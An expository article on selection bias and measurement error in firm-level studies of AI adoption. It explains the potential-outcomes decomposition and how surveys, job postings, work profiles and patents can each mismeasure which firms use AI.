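# Selection bias and measurement error in firm-level studies of AI adoption

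## What a firm-level study of AI adoption tries to estimate

Firm-level studies of AI adoption compare businesses that use artificial intelligence with businesses that do not, to estimate how AI affects sales per worker, payroll and profits. Selection bias arises because firms that adopt AI differ from other firms in ways that would affect their results even without AI. Measurement error arises because researchers rarely observe AI use directly and have to infer it from survey answers, job advertisements, company reports or bills. "AI adoption" therefore always means a firm's use of AI as recorded by a particular data source, and the choice of source matters a great deal.

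Existing estimates of the share of firms that use AI differ more than tenfold. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. The US Annual Business Survey of 2019 put the share at 3%, a newer Census Bureau survey put it at 5% in February 2024, an official British survey at 9% in 2023, and the consultancy McKinsey at 88% in 2025. The paper's own survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia gives 69%.

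Some of this spread is real, since AI use grew quickly over those years, but the dates cannot account for all of it. In November 2025, 78% of the US firms in the executive survey used AI, while the Census Bureau's figure for December was 18%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes much of this kind of gap to weighting, which makes some firms' answers count more than others'. Even so, two researchers with identical sales and employment records would sort the same firms into different groups if one used the broader measure and the other used the narrower one. Their conclusions about AI could differ for that reason alone.

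### The parts of a study

A study of this kind has a set of firms, a variable that marks which of them use AI, an outcome, and a comparison group. For example, *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) studies 510 large US companies that belonged to the S&P 500 share index between 2016 and 2025. Its adoption variable is a score from 1 to 5, which a language model assigned after reading the passages about AI in each company's annual report. The outcomes include net profit margin, revenue per employee and capital spending. The comparison group is the companies with low scores.

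Profit margins were higher at companies that used AI in production or had built it deeply into the business. Revenue per employee showed no significant association with the score. Yu and colleagues rightly describe these relations without making a causal claim, since a company with high margins can afford to spend on AI and the margins may have come first. To know how AI affected these companies, one needs to know how they would have performed without it.

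### The counterfactual and the effect on adopters

An adopter's counterfactual is what would have happened to it had it not adopted. The standard notation gives every firm two possible outcomes for the same period, Y(1) if it uses AI and Y(0) if it does not. The effect of AI on that firm is Y(1) − Y(0). Each firm either adopts or does not, so only one of the two outcomes ever occurs. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. As Cunningham stresses in the textbook chapter *Potential Outcomes and Randomization*, a bigger dataset does not help, because the missing outcome never existed.

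Researchers therefore try to estimate an average. The effect on adopters is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) across the firms that adopted, written E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1]. Here D is 1 for adopters and 0 for other firms, and E[ ] is an average over the group named after the bar.

What the data contain is something else, namely the average outcome of adopters with AI and the average outcome of other firms without it:

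observed gap = E[Y(1) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0]

Now subtract the adopters' average counterfactual, E[Y(0) | D = 1], and add it back again. Nothing changes in total, but the gap splits in two:

observed gap = { E[Y(1) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 1] } + { E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0] }

The first pair of braces holds the effect on adopters. The second holds the selection bias, the part of the gap that would exist without AI. In words:

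observed gap = effect on adopters + selection bias

This is an identity, so it requires no assumptions about firms or AI. Angrist and Pischke's textbook chapter *The Experimental Ideal* illustrates it with hospitals. In a 2005 US health survey, people who had spent a night in hospital during the previous year rated their health at 2.79 on average, on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor), while everyone else averaged 2.07. With almost 98,000 respondents, chance cannot explain the gap. But it does not show that hospitals harm health, because people who go to hospital tend to be sicker to begin with. A larger sample would make the estimate of the gap more precise but would not reduce the selection bias.

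The effect on adopters is also narrower than "the effect of AI". Cunningham illustrates the difference with ten imaginary COVID patients whose years of life are specified both with and without a ventilator. A doctor who knows these outcomes ventilates only the five patients who would benefit, and they gain 4.4 years on average. The other five would have lost an average of 3.2 years on a ventilator, so the average effect over all ten is a gain of only 0.6 years. The raw comparison makes the ventilator look harmful, because the ventilated patients live 0.4 years less on average than the others. Without ventilators, they would have lived 4.8 years less than the others (4.4 − 4.8 = −0.4).

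Managers tend to buy AI where they expect it to be profitable. Even a perfect estimate of its effect on adopters would therefore be a poor forecast of its effect on firms that have not yet adopted it. A government considering subsidies for those firms would need to estimate the effect on them instead.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms, 200 adopt AI. These 200 are well run, and their sales would have grown 5% in the year without it. AI adds 1 percentage point to that growth. Sales at the other 800 firms grow 2%.

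| | 200 adopters | 800 other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Growth without AI | 5% | 2% |
| Added by AI | 1 point | nothing |
| Growth in the data | 6% | 2% |

AI accounts for 1 point of the 4-point gap in growth between adopters and non-adopters, and selection bias accounts for the other 3. Crediting AI with the whole gap would therefore overstate its effect on adopters fourfold. The same error would carry over to estimates for all 1,000 firms. Counting each firm equally, average growth was 2.8%, against 2.6% without AI, so AI added 0.2 points, but crediting it with the whole gap would give 0.8.

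Selection can also hide an effect. Suppose instead that the 200 adopters are struggling firms that turn to AI to cut costs, and that without it they would have grown only 1%. With AI they grow 2%, the same as everyone else, so the economist concludes that AI had no effect, although it doubled their growth rate. The economist cannot distinguish these cases using only records of growth and adoption. A gap of 4 points could equally come from a large effect with no selection or entirely from selection.

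### What counts as one adopter

The example treats a firm as a single unit that either uses AI or does not, but a company may have one or many establishments. The Census Bureau's *Statistics of U.S. Businesses Methodology* defines an establishment as a single physical location where business is conducted. Suppose a supermarket chain's head office uses AI to plan deliveries to 300 shops. There is one adopter if we count firms, but there may be one or 301 if we count establishments, depending on whether a shop that receives AI-planned deliveries "uses" AI. The outcome depends on the unit too. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Census Bureau adds up the employment and payroll of a company's establishments to get the company's totals, so jobs that disappear at one site can be offset in those totals by hiring at another.

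Workers are a third possible unit. The St. Louis Fed economists note that 35% to 40% of US workers reported using AI on the job when only 5% to 7% of businesses in the main firm survey reported using it. They attribute the gap mostly to the narrow wording of the firm question. But the two rates could differ even with perfect wording, because an employee may use a chatbot that the employer never bought, and a firm may count as an adopter because one small team uses AI.

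Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, proposes studying individual AI applications instead of whole firms, where an application is one technology used for one purpose in one business function. One example is the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, which connected an AI assistant sold by the software company SAP to its own archive of about 200,000 pages on past system migrations. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about ninety minutes a day. A typical dataset would record KPMG and a firm that bought an assistant for drafting emails in the same way, as AI adopters. If most adopters resemble the second firm, researchers will find widespread adoption and little measurable effect, whatever the gains at firms like KPMG. Castellacci offers this as one of several possible explanations, since no current data source records the mix of applications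 inside a firm.

The estimate also depends on the kind of AI studied. Predictive AI classifies, scores or forecasts from existing data, such as which loans will default or how much milk a shop will sell. Generative AI produces text, computer code, images and other content. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought generative AI to a mass public, so findings from the 2010s are largely about predictive AI, while a study that runs from 2016 to 2025 covers two rather different technologies. The headline rate in Yotzov and colleagues' survey also includes robotics and autonomous vehicles, and only 41% of firms reported generating text with language models.

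In Danish data that Castellacci reviews, firms with science-trained workforces are more likely to adopt machine learning and related tools, while firms with graduates from other fields are more likely to adopt generative AI. The selection bias in a study of one technology therefore cannot be used to infer the bias in a study of the other. Of the 44 firm-level studies in Castellacci's review, 13 record the type of AI and only four compare types.

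### Where the adoption variable comes from

In surveys, executives or managers say whether their firm uses AI. Job postings and employees' résumés are less direct evidence. *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) uses them to measure a firm's investment in AI by its AI-skilled staff. Patents identify firms that invent something with AI in it, and trademarks identify firms that market such things. Castaldi, Castellacci and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring AI innovation with trademark data* that the two groups of firms differ. Company reports contain what managers tell investors about AI. Payment records show which firms pay AI vendors, and usage records show what one vendor's customers do with its product. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), for example, studies accounts on the business version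 of ChatGPT. Administrative records, the payroll, tax and business-register data that governments collect for other purposes, mostly supply outcomes such as employment and sales, which researchers link to an adoption variable from another source.

Babina (2026) argues in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that these sources measure different things, rather than the same thing with different accuracy: invention or use, in-house development or purchases, actual activity or investors' beliefs about it. For example, a firm that only buys AI does not appear among the patent holders, and one vendor's records make a firm that buys only from a rival look like it has no AI.

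### Three ways to go wrong

That rival's customer is an example of misclassification, the first threat to any estimate, in which the data source records adoption wrongly. If the researcher puts the firm in the comparison group, the study compares users partly with other users, which tends to shrink the estimated effect. Similar errors arise when the data record adoption in the wrong years. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) labels a firm an adopter in all of its years if it had at least one AI-related position in any year from 2010 to 2022. A firm that created its first such position in 2022 therefore counts as an adopter in 2010.

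Adopters may also differ from other firms to begin with, which is the selection bias in the identity. In the same dataset, adopters spend on average about 46 times as much on research and development as non-adopters. Among British firms, Yotzov and colleagues find that adopters are larger and more productive and pay higher wages. These differences suggest that selection usually makes AI look more beneficial than it is, but they do not prove it, because AI may have produced part of them. Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer (2025), in *Adoption of AI by Firms*, explain the link with size in both directions, since large firms have the money and staff to adopt AI, and AI may help firms grow.

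Finally, the study may be too short. A firm that buys AI in January has to train people and rearrange work before much can change, and the disruption may hurt its results for a while. The Smith School of Business' *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* followed AI-skilled employment at US public companies over 15 years and found productivity gains that built up over several years. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey seem to expect something similar. About 89% reported no effect of AI on productivity over the previous three years, but the average prediction across the survey was a gain of 1.4% over the next three. The executives may be too optimistic, but a researcher whose data stop at the date of that survey would find much the same near-zero effect whether they were right or wrong.

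## How business surveys count AI users

In a survey-based study, the adoption variable starts as one person's answer to one question about one firm. The published rate depends on which firms the statistical office asked, which of them replied, who filled in the form, what the question counted as use and how the office weighted the answers. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) illustrates these steps well because the Bureau documents its procedure in detail and has twice reworded the AI question while the series was running. According to *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics* (Jarmin, 2026), the Bureau also asks about AI in its Annual Business Survey and in a survey of management practices, but neither produces a new figure every two weeks as the BTOS does.

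### Which firms receive the question

Each year the U.S. Census Bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses with employees, from nearly every industry outside farming and government. It splits them into six panels of about 200,000 and sends questions to one panel every two weeks (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, 2026). Each business therefore receives the questions every 12 weeks for a year, then stays out of the sample for at least another year. A researcher can observe the same business at most five times during its survey year, and rarely in the years before or after.

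The Bureau samples the same percentage of businesses from each industry in each state, so the sample resembles the population of US firms, about 57% of which have fewer than five employees (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of workers.

The sample also comes from a slightly outdated list. For the year that began in July 2025, the Bureau used its 2023 business register and consulted newer records only to remove firms that had closed or did not belong in the survey, so a firm founded in 2024 could not be selected. Because younger firms use AI more often in Yotzov and colleagues' data, this omission probably makes the published rate a little too low.

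One company can also receive several forms because the U.S. Census Bureau selects businesses by tax number. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)* tells recipients to answer separately for each business that a letter names. A company with three tax numbers could appear in the data as one adopter and two non-adopters.

### Who replies

The survey is voluntary. Based on its first year, the U.S. Census Bureau (2024) expected a response rate of at least 30%, but by late 2025 only about 20,000 of the 200,000 businesses in a panel, or about 10%, were replying. The Bureau also put a longer set of AI questions to the whole sample between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 businesses, again roughly 10%, answered this AI supplement (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*).

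The Bureau adjusts for the missing 90% by weighting. It sorts the businesses in each state into three size groups (up to 4 employees, 5 to 19, and 20 or more) and raises the weights of those that replied until they represent everyone in their group. Then it does the same for size groups within each industry. This corrects for differences in reply rates by business size, state and industry. It cannot correct for a difference in reply rates between AI users and non-users of the same size in the same state and industry, because they get the same weight.

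Suppose such a group contains 10,000 firms, of which 2,500 (25%) use AI. If 7% of users and 11% of non-users reply, the Bureau receives 175 forms from users and 825 from non-users, and measures an adoption rate of 17.5%. If 13% of users and 9% of non-users reply, it receives 325 and 675, and measures 32.5%. In both cases it receives 1,000 forms, a response rate of 10%, so it could not detect the error from the replies.

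The published margins of error do not cover this risk, since they reflect only random sampling error. With 20,000 replies and an estimated rate of 18%, that margin is roughly half a percentage point. Without any assumption about the firms that did not reply, the true rate could lie anywhere between about 2% and 92%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the estimate depends on the assumption that firms that did not reply use AI at the same rate as comparable firms that did, and the survey itself cannot test this.

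### Who answers for the firm

The Bureau sends its invitation to the address it has on file, and whoever handles that mail can fill in the form. At a five-person firm this is probably the owner, who knows the whole business. At a company with 5,000 employees it may be someone in accounts who doesn't know what the marketing department uses. In the last four surveys of 2025, 10% to 11% of respondents answered "do not know" to the AI question. The Bureau includes them in the total when it calculates the percentage of users. Leaving them out would raise a rate of 18% to about 20%, and counting them all as users would raise it to 28% or 29%.

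Yotzov and colleagues avoid most of this problem by asking executives. In the United States and Britain, recruiters telephone the firm to confirm a person's position before adding them to the panel. About 70% of the US respondents and over 90% of the British ones are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. Respondents are unpaid, which the economists consider an advantage because paid online surveys of executives can attract impostors. An executive is also likely to know about company-wide purchases.

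### What the question counts as use

From September 2023 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". Its examples were machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the phrase was kept narrow to leave out simple tasks like drafting emails. A furniture maker that used a chatbot to write its advertisements but no AI to build its tables would correctly have answered no.

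On 17 November 2025 the Bureau replaced the phrase with "in any of its business functions", and the measured rate rose from about 10% to 17%. Some of that could have been real growth, because a government shutdown had interrupted the survey for six weeks. But under the old wording the rate had risen by only 3.9 points in the year to September, or about a third of a point a month. At that pace, two months of growth would explain less than one point of the seven, and the rest is almost certainly due to the new wording. A researcher who joined the two series without an adjustment would mistake the effect of the wording change for a surge in adoption.

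Allen calculates that the change raised the measured rate by 159% in manufacturing and by 47% in professional services such as law and consulting. These figures imply that the rate went from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing and from about 23% to 33% in professional services. A professional-services firm was almost five times as likely as a manufacturer to count as an adopter under the old question, but less than three times as likely under the new one. Comparisons of adopters with other firms in the older data therefore reflect differences between industries more strongly, since many manufacturers that used AI in the office were counted as non-users.

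The two-week window also makes a firm that uses AI only to prepare its quarterly accounts a user in some rounds and a non-user in others, as though it had adopted AI, given it up and adopted it again. Yotzov and colleagues ask which technologies a firm is "currently using", and such a firm could include AI in its answer in any month.

### The switch to "Super Intelligence"

The Census Bureau made the second change to comply with Executive Order 14434, a White House order of September 2026, and not to improve measurement. Since 19 October 2026 it has asked businesses about their use of "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note in brackets that this is the new name for AI. The question still covers every business function. The software developer Willison (2026) noted the change in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. The Bureau changed its examples at the same time, and they now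 include generative SI for marketing or coding, SI-powered forecasting, and computer vision for quality control.

The new name could lower the rate by confusing respondents, and the more concrete examples could raise it by reminding them of tools they had forgotten. So far neither effect is visible. The last survey under the old name gave 24.6%, and the first two under the new one gave 24.2% and 25.0%, according to Census figures in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table kept by the consultancy Kent Applied. Changes of this size are ordinary. The rate fell by 1.4 points between late January and early February 2026, when the question did not change.

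A 12-week comparison is better because it covers the same panel both times. The panel with a rate of 24.2% under the new name had a rate of 21.8% twelve weeks earlier, a rise of 2.4 points. The next panel's rate rose by 2.6 points. In the four surveys before the change, the 12-week rises ranged from 2.1 to 3.2 points. The change of name has therefore had no detectable effect on the national rate, although two surveys are too few for a firmer conclusion, and the name and the examples may have had small effects that cancelled out.

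### Europe's list and the missing half

The statistical offices of 32 European countries run a comparable survey, coordinated by Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency. The questionnaire lists eight technologies, including speech recognition, image recognition and the generation of text or speech, rather than leaving respondents to decide what counts as AI. It asks whether the firm uses any of them for any business purpose. Firms that do are then asked which purposes. The most common answer is marketing and sales, at 35%, while only about 21% name production.

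In an analysis for the St. Louis Fed, Alexander Bick and four co-authors used these answers to estimate how many AI users the old American question had missed. The European data include each country's share of firms that use AI in production and its share that use AI for any purpose. The two shares rise together across countries, and the broader one is on average five times the narrower one. Early in 2025, about 7% of US firms used AI in production. If US firms had followed the European pattern, 34% would have used it for any purpose, about the same as in the Netherlands.

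When the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in any business function, 17% said yes, half the predicted share. The gap is actually larger, because the rate of AI use in production had reached 10% by October 2025, which under the European pattern implies 45.4% for any business function.

Bick and co-authors look at two differences between the surveys. Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than 10 employees, but leaving them out of the American survey barely changes its rate of AI use. They think the list of technologies is a more promising explanation. Someone who would answer no to a general question about AI may answer yes after seeing speech recognition on a list. The supplements to the Census survey support this explanation, since they ask about more technologies or more business functions and find higher rates.

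Allen suggests that some American respondents, used to the old question, may have kept reading the new one as a question about substantial use. That could have played a part in November 2025, when the panels had already answered the old version, but it is a weak explanation for the figures since. The Bureau replaced the whole sample on its annual schedule at the end of July 2026, so most of the new respondents had no recent experience of the old question, yet the rate rose only from 21.5% to 21.8%.

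The prediction may also have been too high. European respondents could report using AI for marketing separately, but before November 2025 American respondents could only answer yes or no to using it in "producing goods or services." Some that used AI for marketing or administration may have said yes because they had no other way to report it, and a consultancy could fairly regard most of its work as producing services. If so, the American 7% already included much of the use that Europeans report under other headings, and multiplying it by the European ratio counted that use twice. The prediction also extrapolated from few countries at the upper end of the European range, since only Austria and Sweden had higher production rates than the United States.

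The existing data cannot separate these explanations. Someone would have to put both questionnaires to random halves of the same sample.

### Counting firms or counting jobs

An AI adoption rate of 18% can mean that 18% of firms use AI, or that 18% of workers work for firms that do. The second measure, the employment-weighted rate, is usually higher because large firms are more likely to use AI. Willison's averages for the 12 weeks to early October 2026 and Allen's figures on the size of US firms are enough to calculate both rates.

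| Employees | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Firms that use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 49 | 95% | 26.6% | about 22.6% |
| 50 to 99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100 to 249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

The 22.6% figure is a simple average of the rates for the four smallest size groups in the Census data. Weighting each group's rate by its share of firms gives about 23%, while weighting by its share of jobs gives about 34%. Both calculations use the same survey answers, but the largest firms account for more than half of the job-weighted total and less than 1% of the firm-weighted total.

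The Annual Business Survey shows a proportionally wider gap between firm and employment-weighted rates in the years before generative AI. According to Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?*, fewer than 6% of firms in the 2018 edition used AI-related technologies, or 18% weighted by employment. Over half of firms with more than 5,000 employees used them. Estimates from the 2019 edition are lower, at 3% of firms and 13% weighted by employment. The employment-weighted rate was thus more than three times the firm rate in the 2018 edition and more than four times in the 2019 edition. It was less than twice the firm rate in the winter of 2025–26, when the Census supplement found 18% of firms and 32% weighted by employment. The surveys asked different questions, but the narrowing is consistent with cheap chatbots spreading to small firms.

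The right adoption rate depends on the question. The firm-weighted rate suits a study of how many firms have changed their practices, while the employment-weighted rate suits a study of how many workers AI might affect. Results can mislead when a study weights its adoption rate by firm and its outcomes by employment, or the reverse.

### Why executives report 78%

The 78% that Yotzov and colleagues found for US firms in November 2025 is employment-weighted, as Allen explains, so it should be compared with the Census Bureau's 32% for the same winter, not with the 18%.

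Weighting by employment accounts for 14 of the 60 percentage points between 18% and 78%. That is less than the St. Louis Fed and Allen seem to expect, since both attribute much of the gap to how firms are weighted. Reweighting the Census answers by firm size could not produce 78%, because an average cannot exceed its highest component, which was 37% in May 2026, among firms with 250 or more employees. The remaining 46 points must come from differences in the question, the respondents or the firms that agreed to take part.

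The breadth of the survey question probably accounts for a good share of the 78% adoption rate in the US. Executives see a list of machine-learning uses, content creation, text generation, robotics and autonomous vehicles, with a box for anything else, and a firm counts as an adopter if its executive ticks any one of them. Counting only firms that use large language models lowers the rate to about 54%.

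When a survey weights firms by employment, the choice of respondent matters most at large companies. They have the most influence on the result, and an ordinary recipient of the Census form there is least likely to know what every department does. A finance chief has a better view but may also feel pressure to report using AI. Allen notes that soon after ChatGPT appeared, managers worried about data security and had reason to keep quiet about AI, whereas senior leaders now face pressure to present it as an efficiency measure. No one has measured how far this pressure raises the reported adoption rate.

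Firms that join a survey panel may also be unusual in their use of AI. Yotzov and colleagues show that sales and employment growth in their US and British panels closely follow the national figures. This is good evidence that the firms grow at typical rates, but it does not show that their use of AI is typical. Executives who volunteer for a monthly central-bank survey, partly to receive its results, may well take more interest in new technology than those who decline.

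To get the headline figure of 69% for four countries, Yotzov and colleagues weight each country by the number of firms that replied. Britain and Germany, with about 2,500 each, therefore count for more than the United States, with about 1,000. Germany's rate is 65% and Australia's 59%. Weighting by the size of each economy would bring the average closer to the American rate.

| Source | Who answers | What counts as use | Rate by firm | Rate by employment |
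|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey, autumn 2025 | anyone at the business | producing goods or services, last two weeks | about 10% | |
| Census survey, from November 2025 | anyone at the business | any business function, last two weeks | 17% | |
| Census supplement, winter 2025–26 | anyone at the business | any business function | 18% | 32% |
| Executive survey, US, November 2025 | mostly senior managers | any technology on a list | | 78% |

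Estimates in Britain vary just as widely. A survey by the London School of Economics and the Confederation of British Industry found that 25% of firms had made specific investments in AI by 2024. The Institute of Directors found that 49% used it in 2025. The Bank of England's panel, which supplies the British part of the executive survey, found 61% in the spring of 2025 and 71% the following winter. Estimates can therefore change by 10 points within a year even when the question and the kind of respondent stay the same.

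The government ran its own survey, with 3,503 telephone interviews between 7 January and 21 April 2026. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, covers the share of staff who use AI, how often they use it, which business areas are involved and how much the firm spends. It also treats intensive adopters as a separate group. These measures are more useful for studying effects than a yes-or-no question because they separate light users from heavy ones. However, the report appeared in October 2026, six months after the last interview, and adoption can change noticeably in that time. The US Census rate rose from about 20% to 25% between April and the start of November.

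### Use that the respondent does not see

A firm can use AI without the person who answers the survey knowing it. The Census supplement has a separate question on whether workers use AI in their tasks. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, workers did so in 23% of firms (41% when weighted by employment), while only 18% of firms reported using AI in a business function. At least 5% of firms therefore did not report using AI in a business function even though their workers used it. The reverse also occurs, for instance when software runs a process that no employee touches. The share of firms with either kind of use lies between 23% and 41%, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

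Even the Census figure for workers, which puts 41% of them in firms that use AI, looks too low. In the Real-Time Population Survey, which questions individuals instead of firms, about 41% of the US workforce said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. If that is right, firms where somebody uses AI must employ more than 41% of workers, unless everyone in those firms uses it. Census respondents must therefore have missed a lot of use by their colleagues, unless the difference in coverage matters a great deal, since the Census survey leaves out government workers and the self-employed.

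Allen doubts that unreported use by employees still explains much of the disagreement between surveys, because executives already report such high rates. That argument holds for the executive survey, where few firms could still have unreported use, but not for the Census survey, where about three quarters of firms still did not report using AI in the autumn of 2026.

AI that comes inside other products is harder still to record. A shop may rely on fraud checks in its card terminal, or a haulier on route planning in its navigation software, without either thinking of it as AI. Brookings cites a survey in which only 36% of respondents realised that everyday products such as navigation apps and virtual assistants use it. Business owners are unlikely to be much better at this than everyone else. A list of technologies helps to some extent, though it can only prompt people who know what their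 software does. Payment data avoid the question of what people notice, and they give a much higher figure than the Census survey: more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026)

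## Job postings, patents and company reports as signs of AI use

Job postings, employees' published work histories, patents and listed companies' reports to investors can also show signs of AI use without a survey. Economists like these records because they identify thousands of firms by name and often go back a decade or more. But they were written for other purposes, such as attracting applicants, protecting inventions or impressing shareholders, so researchers have to decide which wording counts as evidence of adoption.

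Estimates of AI use from job postings, patents and company reports can differ greatly from survey estimates. In November 2025, the Census Bureau's survey found that 17% of US firms used AI, while Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs website Indeed, found that only 5.7% had a job posting that mentioned AI.

### From a job advert to a number

The simplest method is to use a fixed list of terms. Burning Glass Technologies, a data company now called Lightcast, gathers job adverts from more than 40,000 job boards and company websites, removes duplicates and tags each advert with standard labels for the skills it requires. A researcher lists the labels that indicate AI, such as machine learning or computer vision, and counts every advert that has one. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues used this method in an early and influential study of online vacancies, published in 2022. Other researchers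 still borrow from its list of AI skills, and Yu and colleagues took most of their search terms for company reports from it.

A fixed list leaves out skills that its compiler did not think of, and it can catch jobs that have little to do with AI. Babina and colleagues therefore measured how closely each of about 15,000 skills is tied to AI in the adverts themselves:

score of a skill = adverts that require the skill and mention AI ÷ all adverts that require the skill

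An advert counts as mentioning AI if its required skills or job title include artificial intelligence, machine learning, natural language processing or computer vision. A skill's score is the share of adverts requiring it that also mention AI. TensorFlow, a software library for building machine-learning models, scores 0.9, and Microsoft Office scores 0.003. An advert's score is the average over all the skills it requires, and the advert counts as AI-related if that average is above 0.1. The firm's measure for the year is the share of its adverts that are AI-related.

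The slides *Measuring Firms' Technology Use with Employees' Job Data* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2021) give examples of how job adverts are scored for AI skills. One advert asks for eight skills, with scores ranging from 1 for machine learning and 0.63 for text mining to 0 for communication. The scores add up to 2.34, so the advert averages 0.29, well above the cutoff for an AI job. Another, for a "developer programs engineer", asks for TensorFlow and eight ordinary skills and averages 0.15.

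Because the score is an average, it depends on how the employer words the advert. If the second employer had added five skills unrelated to AI, the score would have fallen just below 0.1 and the same job would not have counted. Python, a general programming language, scores 0.12, so an advert that asked only for Python would count. Babina and colleagues' results hardly changed when they tried cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.15, or when they removed general programming and statistics skills from the list. Borderline adverts therefore seem to matter little across many large companies, but a single one could determine how a small firm with two adverts a year is classified.

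### From adverts to employees

Job postings show the workers a company is seeking, who may never be hired. In postings data, a company that searches for machine-learning engineers and finds none looks like a heavy investor in AI, while one that gains AI staff by buying a start-up does not. For their main measure, Babina and colleagues therefore searched about 535 million online work profiles from the data company Cognism for the 67 terms most closely tied to AI. Someone counts as an AI worker in a given year if one of these terms appears in their job title or description, or in a patent, publication or award from that time. The researchers calculated AI workers as a share of each firm's US employees and related the change in that share between 2010 and 2018 to the firm's growth.

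The share is tiny, though it rose from 0.04% in 2007 to 0.29% in 2018 across US listed companies. The data also lag because people are slow to update their profiles. The economists had a copy from July 2021 but used no data from after 2018.

Babina and colleagues describe a firm's share of AI job adverts and its share of AI employees as highly correlated, which seems an overstatement. In 2018 the rank correlation between the two was 0.48, where 1 would mean that both rank firms in the same order. After adjustment for size, industry, location and other characteristics, it was 0.50, down from 0.65 in 2010. Many firms must therefore rank high on one measure and low on the other.

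### Firms that hire no specialists

Both measures are based on specialists. An insurance broker with 40 employees that buys everyone a chatbot subscription but hires no engineers has an AI share of zero, the same as a broker with no AI.

To test whether leaving out bought-in AI software mattered, Babina and colleagues also counted employees whose job descriptions mention it. The measure's association with sales growth became slightly stronger. That is reassuring for listed companies up to 2018, when firms often needed specialists to set up AI. It is less reassuring today, because an employee can start using a chatbot within minutes and may never mention it on a profile. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) applies a measure of AI-skilled jobs to productivity growth up to 2024. By then, many firms with few AI specialists were probably using AI in everyday work.

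Coverage favours large and white-collar employers. The Burning Glass data contain 60% to 70% of US vacancies, but miss those advertised only offline, and about a third of the adverts do not name the employer. Listed companies employ only about a quarter of US workers, but they post 38% of the adverts that Babina and colleagues could use and about half of the AI-related ones. The work profiles slightly over-represent highly skilled employees.

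Counting a firm as an adopter if it posts a single advert that mentions AI, as Indeed Hiring Lab's analysis does, also favours large firms because they post more adverts. If each advert at every firm had a 1% chance of mentioning AI, a firm that posted two adverts would have a 2% chance of counting as an adopter, and a firm that posted 100 would have a 63% chance. Indeed Hiring Lab finds an adoption rate of 1.3% among the third of firms with the fewest adverts and 49.9% among the top 1%. Large firms do use AI more, according to Census data, but part of this gap would exist even if they did not.

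The same arithmetic is a bigger problem in studies of growth. An expanding firm posts more adverts, so it is more likely to count as an adopter even if AI had nothing to do with the expansion. A firm that uses AI to manage without new staff posts fewer adverts and may disappear from the data. The adoption variable then partly measures growth, the outcome being studied. Using the share of a firm's adverts that mention AI, as Babina and colleagues do, largely solves the problem for expanding firms, but the share can't be calculated for a firm with no adverts.

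Job postings, like the Census data, record what firms say, although Indeed Hiring Lab argues that its postings data show what firms are doing. An employer may mention AI because the new hire will build it, sell it or use it once a week, or because the company wants to appear modern.

### Adverts that mention generative AI

Since the release of ChatGPT, researchers have also used job adverts to find ordinary jobs in which people work with AI. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2026) uses Lightcast's label for generative AI, which covers adverts that require skills with such tools or describe them as part of the work. The paper excludes adverts from staffing agencies and adverts for internships or part-time jobs. An advert for a marketing assistant who will draft copy with ChatGPT counts, so the measure can find some firms that buy AI but employ no one to build it.

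Schubert expects the label to reflect a firm's official policy and to miss much of employees' informal use. The label also depends on hiring, so if a company gives a chatbot to all its existing staff but has no vacancies, the data does not change.

To check the measure, Schubert used a language model to classify what companies said about generative AI on earnings calls, where managers discuss results with investors. Industries in which companies more often reported using it on these calls also mentioned it more often in their job adverts. This is useful but weak support, because two measures will agree across industries as long as both put software near the top and farming near the bottom. A study that compares firms within an industry needs a measure that shows which software companies use more AI. Adverts and earnings calls are also both public statements, so a fashion for talking about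 AI would raise mentions of it in both.

### Patents

In *Return of the Solow-paradox in AI*, Bäck, Hajikhani and colleagues (2022) measured adoption with Finnish job adverts rather than patents. They reasoned that patents mainly show a technology's commercial value to the firms that develop it, and they wanted to know what happens to the firms that use it.

Researchers find AI patents mainly by classification code or by searching titles and abstracts for AI terms. Patent offices classify each patent under an international scheme, and researchers select the codes for areas such as neural networks. However, patent offices revise these categories only from time to time, and search results depend on how applicants word their inventions.

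Whether a firm counts as an AI inventor can depend on whether researchers search patents by classification code or by AI terms. For example, a patent office may classify a patent for a surgical camera that uses AI to sharpen its images under medical equipment only. A search for AI codes would miss this patent, but a search for AI terms could find it.

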